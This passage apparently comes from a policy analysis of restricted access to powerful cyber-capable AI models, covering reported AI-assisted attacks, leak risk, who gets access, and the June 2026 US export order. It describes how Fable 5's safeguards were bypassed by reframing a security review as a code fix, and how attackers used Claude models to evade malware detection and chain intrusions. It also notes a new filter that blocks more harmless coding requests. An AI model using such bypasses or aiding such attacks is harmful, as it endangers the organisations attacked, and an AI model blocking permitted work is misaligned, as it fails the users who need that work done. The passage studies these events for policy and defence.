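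The campaign most relevant to cybersecurity came from Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, before it released GLM-5.3. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, but Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. It then switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because, according to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check the account data behind its claims.

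If the account is right, Fable's safeguards protected Fable but did not stop Zhipu from training a strong cyber model. Defenders can therefore lose part of their lead even when a developer releases a model publicly with good safeguards, because a competitor's safeguards may be weaker. Anthropic also says that copying a model's general reasoning can improve cyber skills even when few of the exchanges are about security. Privileged access has some advantage here because it is hard to collect millions of answers unnoticed through vetted accounts.

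### Attacks with models anyone could use

The best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026 are those that developers reported themselves, because a developer can read what the attacker asked. All the attacks below used publicly available Claude models. The first two used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the others used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models.

| Attackers | What the AI did | Reported harm |
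|---|---|---|
| Extortion ring, 2025 | Helped steal data and extort the victims | At least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare and emergency services |
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | Chained together most stages of the attacks and chose next steps | Break-ins at government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries |
| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 report | Ran phishing and rewrote malware whenever a security product detected it | Email from at least eight organizations; over 300,000 national identity records |
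| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 report | Searched for passwords and keys, explored networks, exported data | In one breach, data belonging to about 200 client organizations |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, 2026 report | Searched for zero-days around the clock and wrote exploits | Student data from one company; citizens' records from a government agency |
| French-speaking activist, spring 2026 | Helped exploit an unknown WordPress flaw and managed other AI agents | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |

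Anthropic (2025) first reported the extortion case, and the victim count comes from OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the original report on the Chinese state-sponsored group. The last four cases come from the September 2026 report.

Governments and other companies have reported similar attacks, usually with less detail about the model:

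- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, of which four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure (The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026)).
- India's cybersecurity agency warned that attackers were using AI to abuse companies' normal business procedures and trigger unauthorized payments (The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026)).
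- Microsoft linked an AI hacking tool called CyberStrikeAI to an attack on an internet provider. The attacker accessed subscriber records and planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026)).
- Google found an AI system that exploited already patched flaws without human input (Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a wider move from single prompts to teams of AI agents.

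Reports of such attacks are increasing quickly. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list compiled by the security writer Daniel Miessler, lists 27 attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. AI carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. It includes only attacks that somebody noticed and made public, and some of them are scams that used fake voices and videos. Only 146 of the 289 entries since 2023 have the strongest evidence grade.

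Sources name the model in 119 of the 289 cases, and those 119 probably overrepresent hosted models, because no developer sees the requests when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine. The absence of open-weight models from the table therefore doesn't mean that attackers rarely use them.

### What a restricted model would have added

Most of these attackers did not need a better tool for writing exploits. The ShinyHunters affiliates usually started with stolen passwords or keys, and the Russian-speaking spies mainly tricked people into approving logins. Keeping Mythos Preview from them probably made little difference, which fits Saxe's view that attackers can get into most networks anyway. The rise in reported attacks is some evidence against Saxe's other argument, that AI tools had not caused a visible surge, but few of the best-documented cases depended on zero-days.

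The Changsha group is the best argument for restriction and also shows its limits. The group, which included two undergraduates, had a system that studied the software in firewalls and similar devices, proposed possible flaws, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a lab. One part of the work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, using only public models. Restricting Mythos evidently did not stop such groups from finding new flaws. But a stronger model could have sped up the process they already had, and they could have swapped it in as Mozilla's engineers did when they replaced Opus with Mythos.

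Reports differ on how much AI helps beginners. Anthropic said in its September report that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and the case of the French-speaking activist supports this. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco studied hackers' AI chat logs and found that AI helped skilled hackers a lot, including with finding zero-days, while novices struggled to get beyond building tools. The difference may partly come from selection, since Anthropic published notable campaigns, while chat logs also include failed attempts.

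A larger sample suggests that preparation is still the most common use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over the year to March 2026. About 69 percent had used Claude to develop attack tools or other capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5 percent had used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year, though the researchers say better detection may explain some of the increase.

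Access to a restricted model would help a skilled attacker who lacks working exploits much more than someone who already has a hospital administrator's password. But the skilled attacker may get the same help by bypassing a public model's safeguards. A bypass of that kind preceded the US export order of June 2026.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose each organization with access has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it at some point during the program. If n organizations leak independently of each other:

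chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

This gives about 22 percent for 50 recipients and 63 percent for 200, roughly the number of organizations in Glasswing after June. The 0.5 percent figure is only illustrative.

Leaks are unlikely to be independent. Recipients share suppliers, and the extortionist who attacked thirty AI companies in four days was reusing one successful method. The table shows how the result changes:

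| Assumption | 50 recipients | 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| Everyone's risk is 0.1% in a quiet year or 0.9% in a bad year, equally likely | 21% | 51% |
| Everyone depends on one supplier, which has a 0.5% risk | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Independent risks of 0.5%, plus a 10% risk at the developer's own contractor | 30% | 67% |

In each of the first three rows, an average of one of the 200 recipients leaks. When risks are linked, a program is more likely to have no leaks, but in a bad year it has several. In the third row, a leak is rare but exposes all 200 recipients' access at once.

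The last row is closest to what happened in April. Cutting the list from 200 organizations to 50 more than halves the total risk, but a contractor working for the developer remains a risk even if the list is empty.

The absence of known misuse proves little. If each of 200 organizations independently had a 0.5 percent chance of serious misuse, and half of all such cases became public, the same method gives about a 61 percent chance of seeing no public case.

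### Borrowed access and a stolen model

The damage from a leak depends on how long it lasts and what the outsider can keep. Based on the weekly chances in *The Oracle's Gambit*, an attacker with two weeks of access to Mythos Preview has about an 8 percent chance of finding a particular flaw and building an exploit for it, compared with 3 percent for an attacker with only Opus 4.6. By that estimate, one attacker gains little from a leak as short as the reported part of the April leak.

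But those estimates may be far too low. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning. An attacker could also run many searches at once. Closing the account stops new searches, but the attacker keeps any exploit already written. After a leak, a developer should check the logs for flaws the outsider may have found and warn the makers of the affected software.

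Theft of the model itself is much worse. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and someone who copies them can run the model without the developer. The thief needs expensive computers to run it, which rules out most small criminals, but can work without monitoring, train the model to stop refusing requests, and pass on copies. As far as the published accounts show, the April group used a model that still ran under somebody else's control.

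*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that a developer gives up control of a model by releasing its weights. Theft takes away the same control. Similarly, new copies of ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, kept appearing online after it was removed from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Researchers later found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, of which 7,596, about 90 percent, had first appeared after the removal (The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026)). There may be fewer new attackers than new panels, since one person can run several panels and some may belong to researchers.

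Giving more defenders access raises the risk of leaked access but has little direct effect on the risk of stolen weights, because defenders send requests to the model and don't receive a copy. A developer that releases a model to nobody avoids leaks from customers' accounts, but the weights it stores can still be stolen.

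## Who is left out and who decides

A short access list reduces the chance of a leak but leaves most defenders without the model. Anthropic began with a short list that it drew up itself. In June 2026 the US government intervened, and for two weeks even the organizations on the list lost access to Anthropic's newest restricted model.

### Who had to wait

| Group | Access to Mythos models in 2026 |
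|---|---|
| Apple, Microsoft and the other launch partners | From April |
| US National Security Agency | From April, reportedly |
| UK government | From April, through its AI Security Institute |
| CISA, the US cyber defense agency | From June |
| European Union | Offered in early June, withdrawn within days |
| Independent researchers | Could apply from October, for the lowest tier only |
| Hospitals, utilities and small firms | Few or none at the launch; could apply from October |

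CISA helps protect banks, power plants and other infrastructure, but in April it lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos while some other agencies had it, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost many of its staff and had not replaced its chief AI officer. By June, CISA had gained access, according to Defense One (2026). By July, it was using Mythos to search government code for bugs, according to three unnamed people cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026).

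Two independent experts at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, wrote after Fable 5's release that they had never used Mythos and were relying on public reports and what partners told them. Many security teams learn about new tools from experts like them.

After the June expansion, Project Glasswing had roughly 200 members in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. These members were still a tiny share of the organizations that attackers can reach.

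### Why slow patchers can lose while large vendors gain

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls most of those left out "trailing-edge organizations". They run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. The paper cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication.

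Many of these organizations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. The paper argues that AI removes this protection by making each attack cheaper. As an invented example, suppose a criminal has a 10 percent chance of extorting $30,000 from a small clinic, so each attempt brings in $3,000 on average.

| Situation | Chance of success | Average takings | Cost of an attempt | Does it pay? |
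|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | $3,000 | $10,000 | No |
| AI makes attacks cheaper | 10% | $3,000 | $1,000 | Yes |
| Large vendors also fix more flaws | 6% | $1,800 | $1,000 | Yes |
| The clinic also installs patches quickly | 3% | $900 | $1,000 | No |

In the third row, the clinic is better protected against any single attack than it was before AI, but it is still worse off because previously nobody thought it worth attacking.

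The paper's main case study is the credit agency Equifax. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, announced a serious flaw and a fix. Equifax's staff patched the systems they knew about but missed an old web application. Attackers got in through it on May 13 and stayed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automatic patching and a proper inventory of systems. Giving the makers of Struts a better model would not have helped Equifax, because the patch was already available.

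*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) made a forecast from economic reasoning, and records since April 2026 support only part of it. Reported attacks using AI have risen sharply, but Mosk found no clear rise in attacks on the flaws that Glasswing firms disclosed. The paper also said that writing fixes was not the bottleneck for most systems. That was fair for large vendors in 2025, but it no longer describes volunteer projects with hundreds of bugs found by AI waiting to be fixed.

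### What a vendor's patch can and cannot protect

When Microsoft uses a restricted model on Windows, the hospital benefits without touching the model. Other parts of its network get no such help.

| What the hospital runs | Who can find and fix the flaw | What is left for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Windows computers | Microsoft | Install the update |
| The scan archive, which contains the image library | The library's maintainers, then the archive's maker | Wait for the maker, then install |
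| A program its own staff wrote to match scans to patients | The hospital, or a firm it hires | Everything |
| A forgotten server or a badly configured firewall | The hospital, or a firm it hires | Everything |
| A scanner whose maker has gone out of business | Possibly nobody | Isolate or replace it |

Organizations that rely on suppliers for security fixes can wait a long time for them. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, had a simple fix that owners of ordinary web servers could install quickly. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, customers with industrial control systems or network firewalls had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to rebuild and test their products. Some never got a fix because the manufacturer no longer existed.

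The hospital needs someone to run a model on the program its staff wrote, and a publicly available model is enough. The public can now use Anthropic's strongest model for this, so being left out hurts the hospital less in December than it did in June, when Fable 5's filters blocked the work. The hospital can hire an approved firm for jobs that still need special permission.

A tool that finds forgotten servers is harder to buy ready-made than one that reviews code. Code is written in a fairly small number of languages, so one review tool suits many customers, but every company's network is different. In a hospital, for example, someone who knows its systems has to connect the tool, check what it finds and decide what can safely be switched off.

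### Access needs people who can use it

Ee and Kraprayoon, who helped develop the idea of differential access in 2025, support restricting the strongest models for a time. But their main criticism in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) is that the time is wasted unless somebody also gets working tools to hospitals, utilities and ports, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for doing so.

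Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed effort modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the US program that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. It would start by deciding whom to help first. That choice could be based on reach, which favors cloud companies and security firms with many customers, or on the consequences of an attack, which favors water, power, transport and communications. They would also consider recovery time, because a well-protected power grid may be back in hours while a damaged water plant could take days.

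Next, developers, security firms and operators would turn the model into tools for particular workplaces. National laboratories could supply digital twins (simulated copies of physical control systems) for testing, so that a faulty tool would break only the copy. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals, and one of its teams is building hospital-scale digital twins. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, since security firms see little profit in such a small and varied market.

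Finally, engineers would go to the hospital or utility and install the tools with its staff. Ee and Kraprayoon mention a national service program that would train people for this and send them to organizations that cannot match a bank's salaries. They do not say how much the plan would cost overall or how many engineers it would need, and the full plan is untested. Still, events since April fit their diagnosis, because companies with paid staff repaired flaws much faster than volunteers who received findings from a stronger model.

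The obvious defense of Anthropic's first list is that its members protect the most people. One repair to Windows or Chrome reaches more machines than a year's work at any hospital, and Ee and Kraprayoon themselves accept reach as a criterion for choosing members. This is a good reason to admit Microsoft first but a weaker reason to keep others waiting, because a hospital can use a model at the same time as Microsoft. The two still compete for Anthropic's vetting time and computing capacity, and for the engineers who could help them, and each extra member adds some risk of a leak.

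Measuring by reach also gives every machine equal weight. A flaw in one water plant's control system may affect few computers but leave a city without drinking water. The firm that makes or maintains the control system is probably the best choice for early access, since the plant may have nobody to run the model and the firm can pass its repairs to other plants.

### The export order of June 2026

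On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times beforehand and the government had not objected.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

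Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a license before Anthropic could give either model to "any 'foreign person' wherever located" and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered British hospitals, foreign staff at American companies and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said its other models were unaffected, so Glasswing members seem to have kept the older Mythos Preview.

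On Sunday more than 40 security experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The number of signatories later passed 100, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on Monday. That Thursday, a letter from Congress questioned this new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

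Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. Mythos 5 was still limited to the US list while Anthropic and the government worked out how to readmit other partners.

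### The government's reasons and the experts' reply

Lutnick's order did not say what was wrong. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public explanation. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), he said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak, that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*.

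The White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to an unnamed source in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Semafor also reported worries that one approved partner, apparently a South Korean telecom company, had ties to China.

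According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the signatories of the open letter argued that the order mainly took good tools away from defenders, because attackers could get similar abilities from GPT-5.5, older Claude models or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The letter did not deny that Mythos-class models can find flaws and write exploits. The signatories were divided on regulation, but all wanted any controls to follow scientific testing and a public process. The letter's organizer, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios in *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, which defenders also need, had alarmed officials.

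One signatory, Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty program, had read Amazon's report because Anthropic showed it to her. She said the researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it fixed the code when asked to do that instead. The researchers then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the patches. She concluded that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing code.

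Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. This is good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because results on easy flaws don't show whether the jailbreak would also work on flaws that only Mythos can exploit. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no ability to exploit such flaws, and that US government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

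Even if the officials were right to worry, the order was poorly suited to the problem. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable, for whom a jailbreak works equally well, while barring even a careful British hospital. Mythos 5 users did not need a jailbreak, because they already had permission for cyber work. The suspicion about China is a better reason for restricting Mythos 5, but the government has published no evidence for it. Closing the suspected accounts would have been a narrower first step.

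### What the shutdown cost defenders

Nobody seems to have measured the effect on security. The SANS Institute describes frustration among practitioners, and the signatories predicted harm, but neither counts delayed fixes or extra break-ins.

Losing its restricted model for two weeks would have lowered a partner's chance of finding a particular flaw in that time from 52 percent with a model like Mythos Preview to 39 percent with Opus 4.6. This is a rough estimate based on the weekly chances in *The Oracle's Gambit*. Partners that still had Mythos Preview, or could use the newer Opus 4.8, lost less. Most of Fable's users lost little security work because its filters had already blocked much of it.

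The settlement had a longer-lasting drawback. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When the filter was introduced, this affected defenders outside the access program, who had only the public model.

### Objections to a company choosing

Anthropic has a commercial interest in which defenders it chooses. A security firm with early access can improve its products and advertise the fact, while a smaller rival without access cannot check whether the model is as good as Anthropic says. Restricting access also attracts attention, as SANS points out, and Anthropic filed for a stock market listing shortly before the June order. But eWeek reports that Anthropic charged the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the restricted version did not earn more per use.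 A developer that cared only about sales would probably also have admitted more customers in April.

Partners can also have conflicting interests. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and cloud host, a Glasswing partner and a competitor in AI. Its warning led to Fable 5 being taken offline, and The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* notes that this raised questions about commercial rivalry. No public evidence shows that rivalry was the motive, and a responsible partner should report a jailbreak. But when so few companies can test a model, the firms judging it are also its customers and rivals.

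Secrecy makes such conflicts hard to check. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites one source who said the recipients that Anthropic left unnamed in April included the National Security Agency, while the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. There is a real case for secrecy, since a published list would help thieves choose targets. Anthropic could withhold members' names and still publish how many it has in each country and sector, how many are small, and how many applicants it has turned down.

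The first list was also mostly large US firms, as Ee and Kraprayoon observe. This is partly because many of the world's biggest software makers are American, and their fixes help users everywhere. But US hospitals depend on foreign equipment. If a German manufacturer cannot test its scanner with the best model, its American customers stay exposed too.

The US government's involvement made this imbalance worse for a time. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost the offer within days, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) from Chatham House, a London think tank. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that everyone would need in a crisis.

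### Company, government or independent body

| Who selects | Main advantage | Main conflict of interest | Appeal | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Sees how members use the model and can act within minutes | Sells to applicants and competes with some of them | A new application to the same company | Whatever the developer publishes |
| A government | Has intelligence about hostile states and can enforce its decisions | Uses flaws for spying and favors its own country | A license application or a lawsuit | Legislators and courts, partly in secret |
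| An independent body | Has no model to sell and no spies to supply | Depends on whoever funds and appoints it | A panel that did not make the first decision | Could inspect decisions and publish the results |

In theory, an excluded company has more rights against a government than against Anthropic. One Fable 5 customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June order, and it had an arguable case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had long told companies that using software remotely does not count as an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. But the government lifted the controls after 18 days, sooner than most courts would rule. If early access gives defenders a head start of only months, an excluded company needs its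 appeal decided within days for it to be useful.

Governments also change course for reasons unrelated to the defenders. Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the rules if circumstances change, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. DW reports that he could also reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises, which include reporting malicious activity and cooperating on future models. A hospital that obeys every rule could therefore lose access to the model because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government.

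The government is not a neutral judge either. It was fighting Anthropic in court over military use of the company's models, though Sacks denied that this influenced the order. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign targets. An agency that benefits from unpatched flaws abroad has a reason to prefer that few defenders get access, much as it has a reason to keep a flaw secret under the VEP.

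No independent body selects users for the three main programs. A body that handled every application would need a large technical staff and would become a target for thieves. A smaller body could leave ordinary decisions to developers, approve the criteria in advance and hear appeals within a few days. The government could keep the power to block a release or a member if it gave the body its reasons, in secret where necessary. Anthropic has asked for something close to this last arrangement, a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

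Such a body could also test for favoritism. It might remove the names from 200 past applications and ask outside reviewers to decide them again. If the developer had accepted 80 percent of its existing large customers but only 40 percent of applicants it didn't know whom the reviewers rated equally qualified, it would have to explain the difference. Developers already have the records, so this check would take far less work than running the whole selection.

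Even a three-day appeal is too slow for a hospital with an intruder on its network. The hospital needs a fallback that no developer or government can switch off, such as an open-weight model.
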